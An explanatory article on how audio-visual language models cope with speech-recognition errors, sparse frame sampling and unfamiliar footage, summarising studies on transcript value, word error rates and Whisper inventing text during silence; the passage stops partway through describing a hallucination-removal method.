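# How audio-visual language models cope with faulty speech transcripts and missed video frames in unfamiliar settings

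## How these models receive speech and pictures

An audio-visual language model answers questions about video, using pictures and either the sound or a written transcript of the speech. People use such models to search lectures, summarise meetings and look for incidents in long recordings. Most of the models work from a sample of still frames, and many receive the speech as text produced by other software. Information can therefore be lost if the software transcribes a name wrongly, the sample skips the two seconds in which something happened, or the footage looks or sounds unlike anything in the training data. Researchers usually measure the effect of these problems by accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions that a model gets right. They give changes in percentage points, so a fall from 91% to 81% is 10 points.

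### One video, from file to answer

A model might be given a 20-minute recording of a school chemistry lesson and asked who put the copper wire in the left beaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *An Empirical Study for Representations of Videos in Video Question Answering*. The software first picks a limited number of frames, because memory and processing time rule out using all of them. A visual encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns each frame into lists of numbers that describe its content. A second, smaller network, the projector, converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. A token is the unit in which a language model takes its input. In text it is a word or part of a word, while a single frame can take up dozens or hundreds of tokens.

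Speech can reach the language model in two ways. One is as a transcript, the text that automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces from recorded speech. The model receives this transcript alongside the visual tokens. Li and colleagues used a detector to find the parts of the soundtrack that contain speech, then passed only those parts to Whisper-large-v3, an ASR model from OpenAI. Skipping the rest lowers the risk of an invented transcript, which is ASR output containing words that nobody spoke.

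The other design takes audio input directly. An audio encoder with its own projector turns the sound into tokens, as the visual encoder and projector do for the frames, and the language model works from these tokens without a transcript. In both designs, the language model then produces an answer from the question and everything else it has received.

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, music and other sounds, such as clinking glass. It also records only one interpretation of the audio. If the ASR software gets a word wrong, plain text doesn't mark the word as doubtful, and the language model can check it only against the video frames and the surrounding words. Direct audio input keeps the sound, but a model needs an audio encoder and enough training to use it.

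Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WorldSense*, wrote 3,172 questions meant to require both sound and picture, then tested models on silent video, video with subtitles and video with its original audio. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.4% on silent video, 39.3% with subtitles and 48.0% with audio. Qwen2.5-Omni gained nothing from subtitles and 6.0 points from audio, while VITA-1.5 gained 1.6 points from subtitles and lost 1.2 when it had the audio instead. These models and their scores are now out of date, and the test favours audio because some questions concern music or background noise that no transcript records. Even so, the difference between models is a reason not to assume that audio always helps more than subtitles.

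### Counting the errors in a transcript

The standard measure of transcript quality is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, an evaluator lines up the ASR output with a careful human transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts the edits:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words actually spoken.

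Suppose the chemistry teacher says "Well, Priya put the copper wire in the left beaker", which is ten words. The ASR output reads "Priya put the copper why are in the left beaker". The word "well" is missing (one deletion), "wire" became "why" (one substitution), and "are" is extra (one insertion). The WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. If nobody speaks, the number of words spoken, N, is zero and WER is undefined, so transcripts invented during silence need a separate measure.

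WER weighs every word alike, which is a problem for question answering. Compare two other transcripts of the same sentence:

- "Priya put the copper wire in the left beaker"
- "Well, put the copper wire in the left beaker"

Each transcript has lost one word in ten, a WER of 10%. Dropping "well" removes nothing that anyone would ask about, but dropping "Priya" removes the answer to the question and turns a report of what a pupil did into an instruction to the class. The frames may show a pupil's hand at the beaker, but they will not supply the name unless it is written somewhere in view. Two ASR systems with the same WER can therefore differ in how much useful information they give a language model, depending on which words they tend to get wrong. These may include names and technical terms, which are rare in training data.

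### Which frames the model gets

Systems usually pick frames by uniform sampling, which takes them at equal time intervals regardless of what the video shows. Some use a fixed rate, such as one frame per second, so longer videos yield more frames, up to a cap. Others spread the same number of frames over every video. In both cases, the frame budget K is the largest number of frames the model receives for one video. At a capped rate of r frames per second, a video of T seconds yields rT or K frames, whichever is smaller. Once the cap applies, the gap between frames is T/K seconds and grows with the length of the video.

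Sampling the 20-minute lesson at one frame per second gives 1,200 frames. Sampling a fixed 32 frames instead leaves 37.5 seconds between them, and an event shorter than that gap may not appear in any frame.

According to *Video understanding*, Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, the software by default takes one frame per second and processes the audio track directly. At the default low resolution, each frame uses 66 tokens and each second of audio uses 32, so the lesson would come to roughly 118,000 tokens. A model that can hold a million tokens has room for about three hours of such video. Google warns in the guide that one frame per second may miss detail in fast motion or quick scene changes, and lets developers set a different rate.

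Other companies sample video differently. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives a default of two frames per second for its Qwen models. If that would exceed an adjustable cap on the number of frames, the software samples evenly to stay within it. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, AWS's *Multimodal understanding* describes one frame per second for videos of up to 16 minutes and 960 frames for anything longer, or one frame every 3.75 seconds in an hour of video. A table in the same guide contradicts this cap by listing 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video, though AWS also states the 960-frame limit for the earlier Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Nova 2 Lite ignores a video's audio track, so a developer who wants answers about the speech has to supply a transcript.

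Models are still given few frames because processing more takes much more time and hardware. In *SiLVR*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) timed an open model, Qwen-2.5-VL 7B, on the long videos (30 to 60 minutes) in the Video-MME benchmark. With 32 frames, it took 5.2 seconds per video and answered 44.7% of the questions correctly. With 768 frames, 24 times as many, it took 115.8 seconds per video, needed four graphics processors instead of one, and answered 50.8% correctly.

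Instead of taking equally spaced frames, software can choose frames by their content, often by their relevance to the question. This is called frame selection. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 1 September 2026) announced a mode in which the model decides which stretches of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether as frames, audio or transcript. Gemini's developer reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy than with fixed-rate processing. The mode is off by default in the Gemini developer interface.

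### Unfamiliar footage and damaged footage

Domain shift is a difference, in sound, pictures or both, between the data developers used to train or tune a system and the data it receives in use. Video-MME consists of YouTube videos, and so does most of WorldSense. A good score on either shows that a model can handle typical YouTube videos, which tend to be well lit and have someone talking over them.

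Accent is the simplest case. ASR software that was trained mostly on American speakers will probably make more errors on a speaker from Glasgow or Lagos. The accent doesn't affect the video frames, so in a system that relies on a transcript, all the harm comes from errors in that transcript.

Silent surveillance footage has no speech to transcribe, and running ASR over a track of hum and static produces an invented transcript, which is worse than none. The model is left with only the picture. The camera has a fixed view from high on a wall, figures are small, and nothing happens for hours, so a uniform sample of frames will mostly show an empty corridor.

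Clinical video contains both words and images that are rare in everyday speech and video, such as drug names, anatomical terms and views through an endoscope. AWS advises customers against using Nova models to interpret complex diagnostic scans.

Bad weather degrades the view without changing the task. A driver still needs to know whether the car ahead is braking, but fog or rain on the lens hides the brake lights. Wind can also make the audio hard to hear.

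All four shifts are natural, meaning nobody made them for an experiment. Researchers often study corruption, which is deliberate, controlled damage to an input, such as noise, blur, muted sound or deleted words. The experimenter can ask the same question about the same clip twice, once intact and once damaged, and attribute the difference in accuracy to the damage. They can also increase the severity in steps to see where a model starts to fail. Natural footage rarely allows either. A set of foggy street scenes differs from a set of sunny ones in traffic, lighting and quite possibly the questions people wrote about them, so a lower score on the foggy set could have several causes.

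Artificial corruption is less realistic than the conditions it imitates. When software adds fog to footage of a sunny street, the shadows stay sharp and the drivers keep their usual speed. A model that copes with this fog may still fail on a real foggy morning, and one that fails on it may cope with the real thing. Corruption experiments are therefore good evidence of how much a particular kind of damage reduces performance, but weaker evidence of how a system will do in a new place.

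### What a transcript is worth

Although ASR can go wrong in many ways, developers use transcripts because they take little computation and help a lot.

SiLVR, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, gives its language model only text. A captioning model describes each short clip of the video, Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the speech, and the language model, DeepSeek-R1, answers questions from the captions and transcript. The researchers tested the system on eight benchmarks with and without the transcript, keeping the captioner and language model the same. Adding the transcript raised accuracy from 70.7% to 82.7% on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about lectures, and by the same 12.0 points on CinePile, which uses films. The largest gain was 15.0 points, on the long videos of Video-MME, and the smallest was 2.5 points, on MMWorld, which tests prediction and what-if reasoning across several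 subjects.

These gains are probably larger than they would be for a model that sees the frames, since a caption leaves out much of the text on a lecturer's slides. The comparison is also between having a transcript and having none, and a bad transcript might be worse than none because it gives the language model false statements.

Li and colleagues tested models that do receive frames, varying only which inputs they supplied. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on Video-MME, where each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

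| Input | Short videos (under 2 min) | Medium (4–15 min) | Long (30–60 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45.7% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| Question and transcript | 53.9% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| Question and frames | 80.1% | 71.3% | 62.2% |
| Question, transcript and frames | 83.3% | 77.2% | 74.8% |

On short videos, nearly all the benefit comes from the frames. As videos get longer, the frames are spaced further apart and help less, while the transcript still covers every spoken minute. On long videos, the transcript alone beats the frames alone by 9.5 points. In the first row, the model gets close to half the questions right with no video of any kind, using general knowledge and clues in the wording, so a score of 60% or 70% reflects less video understanding than it seems to.

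The result does not hold for the hour-long videos of a second benchmark, LongVideoBench, where the same model scored 42.4% from the question alone, 42.2% with the transcript and 56.4% with the frames. The transcript alone did not help, presumably because the questions are about what the videos show. The benefit of a transcript depends on the questions at least as much as on the length of the video.

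Computing requirements also give developers a reason to use transcripts. Li and colleagues found that a transcript added little to memory use or running time, whereas frames nearly doubled the memory that the smaller models needed. They also compared transcripts with direct audio input. On long Video-MME videos, models given frames and a transcript outscored those given frames and audio by 3.7 points among small models and 3.6 among large ones, but the audio models scored higher on medium-length videos. The audio scores came from another team's tests of its own models, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

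Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *VIRA-Bench*, keeping the transcript and removing the pictures. They used 1,005 clips from one-to-one online English lessons, each 15 to 60 seconds long. Each clip centres on something the teacher does on a shared screen, such as circling a word. They wrote 1,322 four-option questions and gave the models one frame per second plus an ASR transcript. They then removed the video for five of the models.

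Overall accuracy fell from 43.0–59.7% to 35.7–48.9%. This was still well above both guessing and the roughly 29% that two of the models scored from the question and options alone, so the speech carried information about the lessons. Accuracy dropped by 12.7 to 22.0 points on questions about observable evidence (what the teacher did, what the screen showed and how the pupil behaved), compared with 3.0 to 8.9 points on questions about the order or causes of events.

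Gemini 3 Flash's loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. Its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 29.8%, little better than guessing, on questions about what was on the screen. On questions about what the pupil did, it fell only from 61.7% to 52.7%, because pupils often respond aloud and the transcript includes those responses.

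## What transcription errors cost as they become more frequent

The gains from transcripts in the previous section came from whatever text the ASR software produced. To measure how much its mistakes reduce those gains, Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Waves*, transcribed the same set of YouTube videos with six ASR models and changed nothing else.

### Finding where the topic changes

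The task is topic segmentation, which means marking the sentences where a video moves to a new topic, as chapters do on YouTube. The videos come from YTSEG, a collection of 19,299 English-language videos from 393 channels. *From Text Segmentation to Smart Chaptering* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2024) describes the collection, which includes only videos whose creators supplied both captions and chapters. The average video lasts 20 minutes and has nine chapters. The "original transcripts" in this experiment are therefore the creators' captions, and a boundary is correct if the creator started a chapter there.

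Plain accuracy would be useless here. A chapter averages about 21 sentences, so software that never marked a boundary would be right about 95% of the time. Researchers use F1 instead. It combines precision P, the share of marked boundaries that are correct, with recall R, the share of real boundaries that the software marked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a video has eight real chapter boundaries and the software marks ten, four of them correctly. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/8 and F1 is 0.44, or 44 on a scale of 0 to 100. A boundary placed one sentence too early counts as wrong, so a list of chapters that scores near 50 may still be usable.

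Freisinger and colleagues compared MiniSeg+, which uses only text, with MultiSeg, which also uses audio. In MiniSeg+, a text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network uses the whole sequence to estimate the probability that each sentence opens a new topic. MultiSeg works the same way, with a smaller text encoder, but also takes up to two seconds of audio from each side of every break between sentences. An audio encoder, wav2vec 2.0, turns these two windows into another list of numbers, which the system joins to the list for the text before the second network makes its estimate. The researchers trained the text and audio parts together, so the audio encoder could learn which sounds go with a change of topic.

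The experiment is about speech in videos, but neither system receives the frames, so the results may not carry over to a model that also has them.

Both systems were trained on creators' captions. For the test, the researchers replaced the captions with the output of Vosk-small, a lightweight ASR model that runs in real time on an ordinary processor, and of five sizes of Whisper. With the original captions, MiniSeg+ had an F1 score of 48.8 and MultiSeg 53.0. The table shows how many F1 points each system lost with each ASR model.

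| ASR model | WER | Loss for MiniSeg+ (text only) | Loss for MultiSeg (text and audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.6% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Whisper medium | 20.2% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Whisper small | 20.8% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Whisper base | 22.7% | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Whisper tiny | 24.9% | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Vosk-small | 38.1% | 12.8 | 5.8 |

At the highest WER, the text-only system lost about a quarter of its original score, and the system with audio lost about a ninth. MultiSeg scored 47.2 with the Vosk transcripts, still higher than the 44.8 MiniSeg+ scored with the best Whisper transcripts. The choice of Whisper model hardly matters for MultiSeg, since the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest but raises the score by only 0.2 points.

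The losses between 25% and 38% WER come from a single ASR model, Vosk. Vosk is a different kind of software from Whisper, so it may get different words wrong and end sentences in different places, as well as make a different number of errors. The steep drop in the last row is therefore weak evidence that losses accelerate as WER rises.

The WER figures are probably too high. Nearly 20% is a lot for Whisper large-v3 on mostly clear English speech. Creators often leave false starts and filler words out of their captions, so transcribing those words correctly would count as an error.

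### Why the sound helps

Freisinger and colleagues examined the 15 videos in which MultiSeg improved most on MiniSeg+ and often found short pauses, drops in pitch, emphatic restarts, a new speaker, or a burst of transition music around topic changes. The audio encoder receives these cues directly, so they can still indicate a boundary when the transcript is unreliable. Audio helped less when a speaker talked without pausing, or when the same swoosh recurred throughout the video and so didn't signal a topic change.

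However, audio alone works poorly. A version of MultiSeg without text scored 34.9, slightly below the 36.1 that MiniSeg+ scored with the Vosk transcripts. The two systems also use different text encoders, which could explain some of the difference in robustness. The researchers did not test MultiSeg's text encoder without audio on the faulty transcripts, so this possibility remains open.

The researchers also tested both systems on lectures, which are less like the training data. Whisper produced all the transcripts. For the foreign-language lectures, the researchers retrained the systems with multilingual text encoders, still on English videos only. MultiSeg led by 1.8 points on 350 English lectures, 6.9 points on 95 German ones and 20.2 points on 34 Portuguese ones. Presumably, pauses before a new topic carry over from English to Portuguese better than the words that announce it. The Portuguese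 set is small, though, and the lead differed too much between German and Portuguese to reliably predict the lead in a third foreign language.

### An earlier check, with pictures

Six years before this experiment, researchers had some reason to think that ASR errors hardly mattered. In *Look Before you Speak*, Seo, Nagrani and Schmid (2020) trained a model on HowTo100M, a collection of 1.2 million instructional videos with automatic YouTube transcripts. Given the frames and transcript of a short clip, the model had to pick the next sentence from 100 candidates.

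To see whether transcription errors affected the results, researchers corrected the next sentence by hand in 100 examples. The word error rate was 3.3%, and 80 of the sentences needed no correction. The model made the same choice with the corrected text as with the original transcript in 98 of the 100 cases.

This test is much weaker than it sounds. The WER was about a sixth of the lowest in the YTSEG experiment, and the other 99 candidates came from randomly chosen clips, so a small error in the right sentence would seldom make a wrong one seem a better match. The researchers also corrected the sentence the model had to choose but not the transcript it worked from. Some of those input transcripts were far worse, and one of the researchers' examples includes the phrase "got who capacity on the turkey map". The check supports little more than the claim that rare, minor errors in the candidate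 answers did not do much harm to a 2020 model.

The same paper gives an example of a transcription error that did matter, from a related task in which the model had to predict the next step in a set of instructions. The ASR software had turned "deadlatch", part of a door lock, into "dead light". A text-only model predicted a step involving a light, while the model that also received video frames chose the correct step. The frames showed what the speaker was working on, so the wrong word affected that model less.

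Models do not reliably combine their inputs, so pictures do not always work as a check on the transcript. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, had six open models label news videos, hateful videos and sitcom clips. The models received text extracted from the video (an ASR transcript plus any on-screen writing), frames with audio, or all of these together. The text and the frames with audio led to different mistakes. Choosing the right label whenever either input produced it would have raised F1 by a median of 7 points over the better input. In practice, supplying everything together beat the better input by 2 points or more in only 14% of the comparisons. Pipal and colleagues did not vary the number of transcription errors, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the "deadlatch" rescue should be tested for rather than assumed.

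### How many errors a language model tolerates

The remaining experiments involve no pictures, but they are useful for audio-visual models that depend on a transcript because they separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their type.

In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) began with human transcripts of meetings, court hearings and interviews. They had software read the transcripts aloud, then added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, up to ten times the power of the speech. Whisper transcribed each version, with word error rates of up to about 90%. Four language models then summarised the meetings, answered questions about the hearings and interviews, and classified individual remarks, for example as statements or questions.

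For each model and task, the researchers looked for the lowest WER at which the score was significantly below the score on the human transcript. For summaries, this was 7% for Llama 3 8B, 20% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for GPT-4o-mini. For question answering, the order was quite different:

| Model | Threshold, allowing near matches | Threshold, exact answers only |
|---|---|---|
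| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini's threshold drops from 21% to 4% when the same answers are scored by exact match instead of near match, which gives credit for a slightly misspelled name. A developer therefore has to decide how much a misspelled answer matters before deciding what WER is acceptable.

The two models with the lowest thresholds were also the best at answering questions. Llama 3 and Mistral could not process most of the transcripts whole and had to answer from segments, so their scores started lower and had less room to fall. A high threshold can therefore mean that a model copes well with errors, or that it scored poorly even without them. Shapira and colleagues suspect the latter in the classification task, where the thresholds were between 44% and 71% and the scores were low throughout.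 The thresholds also depend on the size of the test, since a loss too small to detect with 281 summaries may still be real.

### Which words matter

Shapira and colleagues then corrected one type of word at a time. They aligned each faulty transcript with the human one and corrected only the verbs, for example, leaving every other error in place. To compare the corrections, they divided the relative improvement in the task score by the square root of the reduction in WER, and averaged the result over the noise levels. A high value means that correcting a few words improved the score a lot.

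In question answering, repairing names scored highest for all four models. For GPT-4o-mini, repairing names scored 0.31, nouns in general 0.21, verbs 0.09 and adverbs 0.07. Its scores for summaries were 0.50 for names, 0.31 for nouns, 0.07 for verbs and slightly below zero for adverbs. The measure favours rare types of word, since correcting them barely changes the WER. Repairing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together gave the best summaries but required many more corrections.

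In this experiment, transcripts with similar WERs could lead to summaries of very different quality. At the highest noise level, repairing those four types of word lowered WER from around 90% to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized these repaired transcripts much better than unrepaired transcripts that also had a WER of about 40%. The errors left in the repaired transcripts were mostly in words such as "the" and "of".

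The classification task was an exception. For all three open models, repairing the small grammatical words that Shapira and colleagues had grouped as non-content words helped more than repairing names or verbs. This makes sense, since the only difference between a question and a statement can be "is it" versus "it is".

### Accented questions and repeated searches

Errors can do further damage when a system uses the faulty text to search for information. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) studied questions that need facts from two or more documents, taking 1,000 from each of three benchmarks. Text-to-speech software read every question in four voices (American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian), and Whisper large-v3 transcribed the speech. The original questions, the documents and the answering model, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same across voices, and the transcription errors affected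 only the questions, not the documents.

Bao tested four ways of finding the documents. Simple search looks for passages that resemble the question. Graph search also uses a map of the names that documents share. Each can be run once or repeated for up to three rounds, in which the language model reasons from what it has found and writes a new query.

The table gives results for one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. F1 here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

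| Question | WER | Simple search | Simple, repeated | Graph search | Graph, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 46.8 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| American voice | 13.6% | 39.9 | 39.9 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| Indian voice | 14.1% | 37.8 | 40.6 | 51.0 | 53.4 |
| Filipino voice | 13.8% | 39.3 | 41.5 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| Nigerian voice | 17.1% | 33.1 | 33.9 | 42.1 | 45.0 |

Simple search lost 13.7 points with the Nigerian voice, and graph search with repetition lost 19.5. On HotpotQA, where the word error rate ranged from 9.4% for the American voice to 14.5% for the Nigerian one, the losses were 10.4 and 14.2 points. On MuSiQue, where the error rate ranged from 5.2% to 7.9%, they were 4.3 and 7.2 points. Bao concludes that the more elaborate systems amplify recognition errors.

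Graph search with repetition lost more points than simple search, but it also started with a higher score. It remained the best of the four methods with every voice on all three benchmarks, except that graph search without repetition beat it by 0.7 points with the Nigerian voice on HotpotQA. As a share of its original score, graph search with repetition lost 30% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 29% for simple search. The difference was a little larger on HotpotQA (19% against 17%) and MuSiQue (19% against 15%). The case against repeated search is somewhat stronger, because adding it to simple search increased the proportional loss on all three benchmarks, from 29% to 34% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

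In one of Bao's examples, a misheard name leads to wrong answers. The question asks which film has the director who was born earlier, *Hanuman Patal Vijay* (the correct answer) or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel*. Whisper transcribed the first title, spoken in the Nigerian voice, as "Honourable Peter Vijay". Simple search then had little to use except the rest of the question, and GPT-4o-mini named the other film. Graph search could still use "Vijay" to reach the right part of the collection, and the answer, "Vijay", earned partial credit. With repetition, the language model carried "Honourable Peter Vijay" into its next query, lost the useful clue in "Vijay", and answered wrongly.

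With the American voice, Whisper changed one letter, writing "Patil" for "Patal". Both single-search systems still scored full marks, but the two that search repeatedly scored 0.67 out of 1. Bao counts this as a failure. However, a system that named the right film but misspelled its title this way would also score 0.67, because two of the title's three words would match, so these systems may have chosen correctly.

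Name errors appeared in 87% to 96% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that a system answered correctly from the original text but not from the transcript. The shares were lower on HotpotQA (67% to 82%) and MuSiQue (54% to 78%). These figures count any capitalised word as a name, and name errors may also have been common in questions that the system still answered correctly from the transcript. The figures fit well with the repair experiment by Shapira and colleagues, but they do not prove that name errors caused the failures. Two simple automatic repairs recovered at most 11% of the loss with the Nigerian voice on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

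Each accent is represented by one synthetic voice, which is weak evidence of how real speakers would fare. As a check, Bao ran Whisper on 500 recordings of Nigerian-accented English. The average WER was 28.9%, well above the 17.1% for the synthetic voice on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But Whisper altered a similar share of names, 40.7% in the real recordings and 43.8% in the synthetic ones, which suggests that the synthetic name errors are realistic. Because the recordings were general speech rather than questions for the search systems, they don't show how many correct answers the systems would lose with real speakers.

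In a second check, which is more informative about WER, Bao transcribed the Nigerian voice again with another ASR model, SeamlessM4T, whose WER was 28.0% instead of 17.1%. Simple search's score rose from 33.1 to 33.3, and the score of graph search with repetition fell from 45.0 to 43.1. The scores barely changed even though the error rate was more than half as high again, presumably because the extra errors mostly fell on words that the searches did not need.

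In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) found a similarly loose connection between transcription errors and wrong answers in Telugu, a language of southern India. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,001 spoken questions from YouTube quiz videos, giving it either an accurate transcript or an ASR transcript, without the pictures. The ASR transcripts had a WER of 30.3%, yet 83.3% of the answers received the same mark with both transcripts. With the ASR transcript, 11.9% of the answers were worse and 4.8% were better. An error in a key word could still make the answer completely wrong. When the ASR model mistranscribed the word for ringworm in a question about its cause, Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

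Only about 10% of the characters were wrong, so many misrecognised words must have been close to the correct ones, which a language model can often guess. The researchers had also used the same ASR model to find the questions in the videos, so questions it garbled beyond recognition may have been left out of the test. If so, its errors do more harm than the test shows.

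## Whisper's invented sentences when nobody is speaking

ASR software can output text even when a recording contains no speech. Researchers call this hallucination, and most of their evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, which produced many of the transcripts described so far. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that Whisper large-v3 is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

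### Why silence produces text

Whisper has an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produces the transcript one token at a time. At each step, the decoder estimates the probability of every possible next token, given the sound and the text so far. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model".

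When someone says "copper wire", the sound makes those two words much more likely than others. The hum of a fridge doesn't make any particular words more likely, so Whisper's word probabilities depend mostly on which words were common in its training text. If the first token is "thank", "you" becomes a very likely second token, and the result is a fluent phrase that nobody spoke.

The training data makes this worse. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They included some segments without speech and trained the decoder to output a special no-speech marker for them. But Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody had manually checked most of the transcripts, so silence, music or noise could come with unrelated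 text. A caption reading "thanks for watching" over a video's closing music would teach the model to associate the music with that phrase.

Whisper has a built-in filter for segments without speech. It discards a segment if the no-speech marker has a probability above 0.6 and the output tokens have an average log-probability below −1 (a typical probability below 37% per token). Invented text often gets through because the decoder gives it a high probability and the no-speech marker a low one.

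### Counting errors when there are no words

Since WER is undefined when the number of words spoken is zero, researchers use the share of speechless clips that yield any text:

Hallucination rate = clips with a non-empty transcript / all speechless clips

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Calm-Whisper* using UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city sounds up to four seconds long. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, though for 55.2% of the clips the text was just "so". Conformer-CTC-Large, an ASR model that labels short slices of sound and can label any of them blank, produced text for 13.52%. The difference fits the explanation based on Whisper's decoder, but the two models also had different training data.

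How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on what counts as text. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 1,810 clips without speech, and it produced output for every one if a lone full stop counts. It produced words for 61.9% of the 42 near-silent clips, 97.0% of the 600 music clips and 89.9% of the 1,168 clips of other sounds. Published rates for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K alone range from 76% to almost 100%, so a remedy should be judged against the same team's result without it.

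### Which sounds, lengths and settings matter

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They used Whisper large-v3 with the same settings on 301,317 audio files. Most of the files came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips. The researchers removed any file whose labels suggested voices or music, and added artificial noise and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the files.

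"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Rarer ones included "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and a credit to a subtitling community. Of the 41,231 different texts, only 1,270 occurred more than once, but those accounted for two-thirds of the invented transcripts.

Rates varied modestly by type of sound, from 31.4% for background noise to 48.9% for sounds of unclear origin. Clip length mattered more. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 recordings to fixed lengths, the rates were 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The same recording often produced different text at different lengths, so a given noise does not reliably trigger a given phrase.

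Most videos contain some speech, so the researchers also took 80 short spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added audio without speech before them, after them or both. With one second of added audio, Whisper produced a repeating loop or a phrase from the researchers' list of known inventions in 0.3% of the files. This rose to 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Pure silence was nearly as harmful as noise. These figures exclude any other invented text.

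Changing the decoding settings helped only a little. A setting that skips long silences lowered the rate of detected inventions to 14.7% at best. Raising the beam size (the number of candidate transcripts Whisper develops in parallel) from one to five increased the rate from 19.5% to 28.2%.

### Invented passages in real interviews

The problem became widely known through *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of speech with pauses. In 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short interview segments through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each segment twice and checked by hand the cases where the two versions differed and contained more words than the human transcript. They found invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with such passages,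 38% included violence, false claims about people, or text such as website addresses that implied a false authority. The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses inventions that are the same in both versions.

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Speakers with aphasia also paused more, with no voice in 41% of their recording time, compared with 15% for the others. A statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other differences linked a larger share of non-vocal time to more invented text, which fits the later experiment with added silence. Within each group, though, the segments with invented text had only slightly more non-vocal time than the rest.

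When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12. Services from five other companies invented none on the same segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed and would have missed any on which only another service failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, reports that newer ASR models also invent text on a set of noise recordings, at rates of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for FunASR.

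### Transcribing only where there is speech

The simplest remedy is to run a speech detector first and give Whisper only the parts of the recording that contain speech, as Li and colleagues did in their video experiments. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech recordings with added sound. Without a detector, Whisper invented so many words that its word error rate (WER) was 104.8%, or more than one error per real word. The SileroVAD detector reduced the WER to 8.0% and the share of files with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. A weaker detector, WebRTC, reduced the WER only to 68.3%.

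They also tried deleting loops and known phrases from the finished transcript, which gave a WER of 17.1%, or 6.5% when combined with SileroVAD. A phrase filter can delete real speech, since people do sometimes say "thanks for watching". The researchers left "thank you" off their list because it is common in real speech.

Voice detectors can also mistake other sounds for speech. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for a version of Silero on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds such as animals and car horns, so nearly 40% of such clips could still reach Whisper.

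### Projecting out a "hallucination space"

Some of the 2026 remedies change what happens inside Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, alter the decoder's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Their method does not retrain the model. For large-v3, it works as follows:

1. Run Whisper on 1,200 speechless clips and record the hidden states at layer 28 of the decoder's 32. Separate the clips that yield text from those that correctly yield none.
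2. Pair clips from the two groups and subtract one hidden state from the other. Both clips are speechless, so the subtraction tends to cancel what they have in common and leave what goes with invented text.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers, to extract the four strongest patterns in these differences. Together they define the "hallucination space".
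4. When transcribing new audio, remove the part of each hidden state that lies in this space.

The last step is a single formula:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

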